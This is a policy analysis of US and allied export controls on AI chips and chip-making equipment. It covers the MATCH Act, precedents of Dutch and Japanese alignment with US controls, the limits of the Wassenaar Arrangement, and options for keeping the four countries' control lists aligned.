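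The charge is weaker against Congress, which wrote the bill. Lawmakers plan to pass it together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports both bills and wants to stop sales of chips as well as chip-making equipment. The administration could apparently keep licensing the H200 because it is a generation older than Blackwell, although Nvidia says it has stopped selling the chip to China, Eastland reported.

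European officials have struggled to use the argument in Washington. When they complained to the White House, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it, according to Digi24. Sjoerdsma had already raised Dutch concerns with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and lawmakers in June, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

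### What earlier pressure achieved

| American step | Allied response | Time taken | What the US gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: objects to the first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China | Dutch license lapses and the machine never ships | Not known | Access to an intelligence assessment |
| October 2022: restricts its own tools, then negotiates | Japan lists 23 types of tool; the Netherlands adopts its first controls | 289 days for Japan, 329 for the Netherlands | Not public |
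| October 2023: claims jurisdiction over older ASML scanners | The Netherlands lists them | Almost 11 months | Leaves the licensing to the Dutch |
| December 2024: applies the FDPR to tools | The Netherlands lists more deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | Four months | An exemption for 33 countries |

The account of 2019 comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by Amuse on X. The machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale itself, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo persuaded Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block it.

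The 2023 case is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act, because the United States asserted control first and withdrew it when the Dutch acted. Supporters can cite it to show that a threat can work, and opponents can cite it to show that BIS could already make one without a new law. The 2024 case is less clear, because the Netherlands was exempt whether or not it added the tools, and its government did not mention the United States when it added them.

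These cases also suggest that the deadline is tight. If it had run from the American rules of October 2022, both allies would have missed a 240-day deadline. With the 60-day extension, Japan would have met it with 11 days to spare and the Netherlands would have missed it by 29 days. The Dutch have since become faster, and their 2024 rule on older scanners took effect the day after publication. They could probably add the missing tools before August 2027.

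The bill's other requirements would be harder to meet in that time. The Netherlands and Japan have no general rule against servicing commercial chip factories, and neither has a list that would stop sales of ordinary goods to a company like SMIC. Their parliaments might have to pass new laws under an American deadline. The Dutch parliament has just voted by a wide margin to oppose the bill.

Opponents of the bill argue that it would also weaken American negotiators. According to Amuse on X, current law tells the president to seek allied controls "to the extent possible", so a president can accept a partial offer. The House text forbids officials from using the extension to settle for controls with a weaker practical effect. Supporters could reply that this ban makes the threat credible, because a president could not drop the threat in exchange for something unrelated. European governments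 had hoped for months that Trump's more pragmatic approach to chip controls would stop the bill.

If the Dutch government refused, the United States could still restrict much of ASML's business directly, because ASML could not easily do without American parts and customers. A US threat is therefore stronger against the company than against the government. But American officials would have to enforce those restrictions without the Dutch government, which is best placed to see what leaves ASML's factories, and smaller suppliers with fewer American ties would have less reason to comply.

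The Dutch government is trying to separate the MATCH Act from the defense bill while preparing for the act to pass. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Sjoerdsma told parliament that even if Congress has voted by then, the US administration will still have to work out how to apply the law.

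## What arrangement could keep the lists aligned as technology changes?

No existing arrangement keeps all four lists aligned. The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot, because Russia vetoes new entries. The quickest option is for the four governments to amend their own lists in parallel. That could take about six months if they all started at once, but it took 17 months in the closest precedent. A new group of chip-supplying states could get them to start together, but the governments would first have to set it up and find a way to include Taiwan.

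### Why Wassenaar cannot do it alone

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, including Russia, change their common list by consensus. According to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a partial deadlock in which members still agree on small updates but Russia has blocked several new entries.

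The latest published results fit SIPRI's description. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covers the Vienna meeting of December 3 and 4, 2025. Members revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement mentions neither AI chips nor chip-making machines. The next plenary was due in December 2026, with South Korea as chair.

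Wassenaar would be slow even without Russia. Members normally change the list once a year, and adding an item can take up to three years under favorable circumstances, according to Allen and Goldston. Governments then have to write the change into their own law. The EU, for example, did not put the December 2025 decisions into effect until November 20, 2026.

The founding text rules out targeting any state, so members could agree on a list entry that requires a license to export AI chips to any destination, as the EU has done, but they could not agree to refuse licenses for China alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association says the mandate covers only items materially related to weapons, so a member could object that a commercial AI chip does not belong on the list.

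Wassenaar is still useful as a place to draft controls. SIPRI found that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls that members proposed and discussed there but could not agree on.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

When Russia blocks an item from the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, the members that want to control it can each add it to their own lists, an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". Each government enforces its own rules, and Taiwan can take part without being a member.

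The best test of alignment so far involves quantum computers, metal 3D printers and related technologies, which the United States listed in September 2024. Japan followed in stages between that month and May 2025, and the Netherlands announced national controls in October 2024. Taiwan listed these technologies in February 2026, 17 months after the United States.

South Korea had to change its law before it could join in. Until August 2024, its trade act allowed controls only on items that the international regimes had agreed by consensus. According to Allen and Goldston, the revised act also accepts "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis for controls. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, reports that South Korea added advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to its list on September 1, 2026. It describes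 the additions as updates from the four regimes. But Wassenaar had announced no agreement on AI chips, so South Korea may have relied on the new wording.

Parallel lists can go only as far as each country's law allows. The Netherlands and Japan can add a chip to their lists, but to restrict engineers' services or sales to named chipmakers, they would need other legal powers or a new reading of their existing ones.

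### Two routes within the EU

The European Commission can add an item to the EU control list for all member states, but only if they have accepted an international commitment to control it. The European Commission (2025) counts commitments made as Wassenaar members, even if Wassenaar has not added the item to its list. This reading lets the EU add items despite Russia's veto in Wassenaar.

Once the member states have accepted a commitment, the Commission consults their experts and adopts the new list. The European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. The dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) show that the Commission published six list updates between 2021 and 2025, each 63 to 91 days after adopting it. The 2026 update took legal effect about seven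 months after the member states accepted the commitments.

Getting governments to commit can take much longer. The United States introduced its performance-density test for chips below the main TPP threshold in October 2023. The EU's version took effect 37 months later, in November 2026, and the formal EU procedure took up only the last seven of those months.

A single member state can move sooner under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation. It must notify the Commission, which publishes the national lists. Allen and Goldston counted five countries that had used national powers in the two years to March 2025: the Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy. Finland has since listed high-performance chips, including graphics processors and Google-style tensor processors, according to Global Sanctions. Other member states can choose to require licenses based on these entries. Allen and Goldston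 found that governments consulted one another too little, and that their laws differed too much, for this to work well.

Neither route produces a list of restricted customers, and the Commission leaves licensing, investigations and prosecutions to national authorities.

Taiwan has no vote in either process, but it can copy the result. Norway, which is also outside the EU, reproduces the EU list in its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). Taiwan usually does something similar, though by November 2026 it had not adopted the EU's entries for AI chips.

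### Trade clauses and exemptions

A trade agreement can legally require a country to align its controls. The US-Taiwan agreement of February 2026 would require this of Taiwan, with tariff exceptions as a possible reward, but it was not yet in force in late November and sets no deadline for the new controls.

This model would be hard to extend to the Netherlands because the EU negotiates trade agreements for its members. Japan has made only a political commitment. In February 2025, its prime minister and President Trump promised to keep discussing how to align policies, including export controls.

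The United States can reward countries for matching its controls by exempting them from some license requirements, as it does under License Exception IEC. BIS alone decides which countries qualify, so it can move quickly, include Taiwan and withdraw the exemption from a country that falls behind. It could also make the exemption conditional on controls on services or customers, although IEC requires matching controls only on items.

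The reward would be weak for AI chips because buyers in Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan can normally already receive them without a US license. BIS would have to impose a new license requirement before it could offer to lift it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 similarly gave trusted allies broader access than other countries, as Park notes, but BIS never enforced the rule. The MATCH Act would use a penalty instead, though only for chip-making tools.

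### A group of chip-supplying states

The countries that supply chips, memory and chip-making tools could form a new regime without Russia. Its members could add items to the control list by majority vote and set a deadline for changing national law.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains, includes some of the likely members of such an arrangement, but it does not maintain a common control list. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* (2025) names the United Arab Emirates and Australia, along with the countries in its title, as participants in the initiative's December 2025 declaration, but not Taiwan.

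Taiwan could join a new export-control regime despite its diplomatic status. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the regime could admit it on the same basis. China would probably object, and some governments might prefer to coordinate with Taiwan informally.

Founding the group could take years. COCOM, the West's Cold War export-control committee, ended in March 1994, and Wassenaar's members adopted their founding text in July 1996, 28 months later. The EU would also have to accept the group's decisions as international commitments before the Commission could add them to the EU list.

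COCOM's history also shows how much a shared list depends on national enforcement. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Japan's Toshiba Machine was supplying the Soviet submarine program with propeller-milling machines, in violation of COCOM rules. Japan strengthened its export-control law under pressure from its allies. A new group could help by checking members' enforcement and sharing information about suspicious buyers, but its members would still need enough investigators. According to Allen and Goldston, BIS received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export-control office in 2025, yet it still relied on outdated computer systems.

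The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Can Taiwan take part? | Services and customers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | All 42 members, by consensus | No, but it can copy the list | Some weapons and military uses; no customer list | Each member |
| Parallel national lists | Each government | Yes | Depends on national law | Each government |
| EU-wide list | Member states and the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No, but it can copy the list | Some weapons and military uses; no customer list | Member states |
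| Article 9 | One member state | No, but it can copy the list | Neither | That member state |
| Trade clause | The parties to the agreement | Yes | Both possible | National law, plus possible loss of trade benefits |
| Exemption | BIS | Yes, if its controls match | Possible as a condition | National law, plus possible loss of the exemption |
| New regime | Its members, under rules they choose | Possibly | Both possible, but some members would need new laws | Each member, perhaps with outside checks |

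### A chip just under the threshold

Suppose a company designs a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,390 on an 800-square-millimeter die, giving it a performance density of about 3.0. It falls just below both American thresholds that could cover it, a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. Its density is also too low for the EU's 2026 entry, its TPP is far below Japan's 6,000, and Taiwan has no TPP control. None of the four would require a license for the chip on performance grounds, but with fast memory it could be very useful for running AI models.

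Suppose the United States decides to control a new AI chip and wants the others to follow. Updating all four lists would probably take five legal steps. BIS would publish a rule, the Netherlands would issue a ministerial regulation under Article 9, and Taiwan would issue a ministerial notice. Japan already has an entry for AI chips and would only have to change the threshold, so it would probably need two steps, a public consultation and a revised ordinance.

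The next table shows the number of steps for each arrangement. The EU procedure counts as three steps after the member states commit: adoption, the period for objections, and publication. The months are estimates based on the dates of earlier changes and assume that every government wants to act.

| Arrangement | Legal steps | Likely months until all four control the chip | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
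| Wassenaar | 8 | 27 to 51, or never if Russia objects | No agreement on AI chips announced |
| Parallel national lists, with Article 9 for the Netherlands | 5 | About 6 | 17 months for the technologies listed in 2024 |
| EU-wide update, which Japan and Taiwan then match | 8 | About 10, or up to 22 if the chip misses the yearly round | 37 months for the EU to adopt the density test |
| Trade clause | 2, for the United States and Taiwan only | No route for the other two | US-Taiwan agreement, with no deadline |
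| Exemption for countries that match | 6, including BIS's recognition | About 6 | The same 17 months, with IEC on offer |
| New regime | 6, including the group's decision | 6 to 9 once it exists | 28 months from the end of COCOM to Wassenaar's founding text |

The Wassenaar estimate includes one to three years for agreement, a year for the EU to adopt the change and three months for Taiwan to copy it. The six-month estimate for parallel lists is based mainly on Japan, whose last revision took legal effect more than five months after consultation began. The Dutch can move much faster, as they did on older scanners in 2024.

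The precedents mostly took longer than the estimates because governments started at different times. Taiwan needs only one legal step to list AI chips, but it had not taken it by November 2026, 49 months after the first American control. A new regime would save time mainly by giving its members a common deadline, since their national procedures would not change.

Even a six-month process may be too slow to keep up with American policy. In April 2025 the US government restricted Nvidia's H20, which closely resembles the chip in this example, but approved sales four months later. Allies that had begun copying the restriction in April would have finished around October, two months after that approval. Park argues that disagreements within the Trump administration over such chips have made American efforts to restrict technology less credible.

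### Should the lists be identical?

One objection is that the four governments work under different legal standards. An EU country must link a national control to public security or human rights. Japan must find that an export would obstruct international peace and security. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany could restrict sales to a single country only through sanctions. A court might therefore reject a control that a government adopted only because Washington wanted it.

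EU countries share an export control law, but their rules still differ. The law allows each country to require a license when an exporter merely has grounds to suspect that unlisted goods are for weapons or certain military uses. Italy, Austria, Finland and Sweden have adopted this stricter rule, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

But legal limits have often proved more flexible than they first appeared. In January 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that Germany had no national authority to control chip-related items, but in July 2024 Germany added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers for restrictions they had previously thought would need new laws. The lists can match even if governments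 give different legal reasons for their controls.

A common list could also favor one country's industry. American toolmakers benefit when Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales that American companies have already lost, and the government with the most engineers and lawyers could dominate the drafting. Allies have more reason to suspect such favoritism when the United States licenses American chips for sale to China.

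That risk also exists with separate lists, because each government can leave its own leading companies' products off its list. Members of a new regime could require every proposal to include a security justification that other countries' engineers can test. They could also share the costs. Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven economic burden on its allies if it wants their cooperation to last.

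Local knowledge is a better argument for keeping some differences. Dutch officials know ASML's machines and customers well, and Taiwanese officials are close to the companies that assemble servers. They may notice a new product or a suspicious buyer before US officials do. A committee that had to approve every change to the lists could delay their response.

A common minimum list would preserve most of this advantage. Each government would have to control the listed items but could immediately add others, as the Netherlands has done under Article 9. National officials would still decide on individual licenses, so a government could list every item and still approve every sale. Members would therefore also need to tell one another about license refusals and consult before approving a sale that another member had refused.

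Identical thresholds would also let chip designers aim just below a single limit, as Nvidia did with the American thresholds. Different thresholds offer little protection against this because a buyer can look for the country with the weakest control. It would help more if members agreed in advance on how quickly each must act when a new chip appears just below the threshold.
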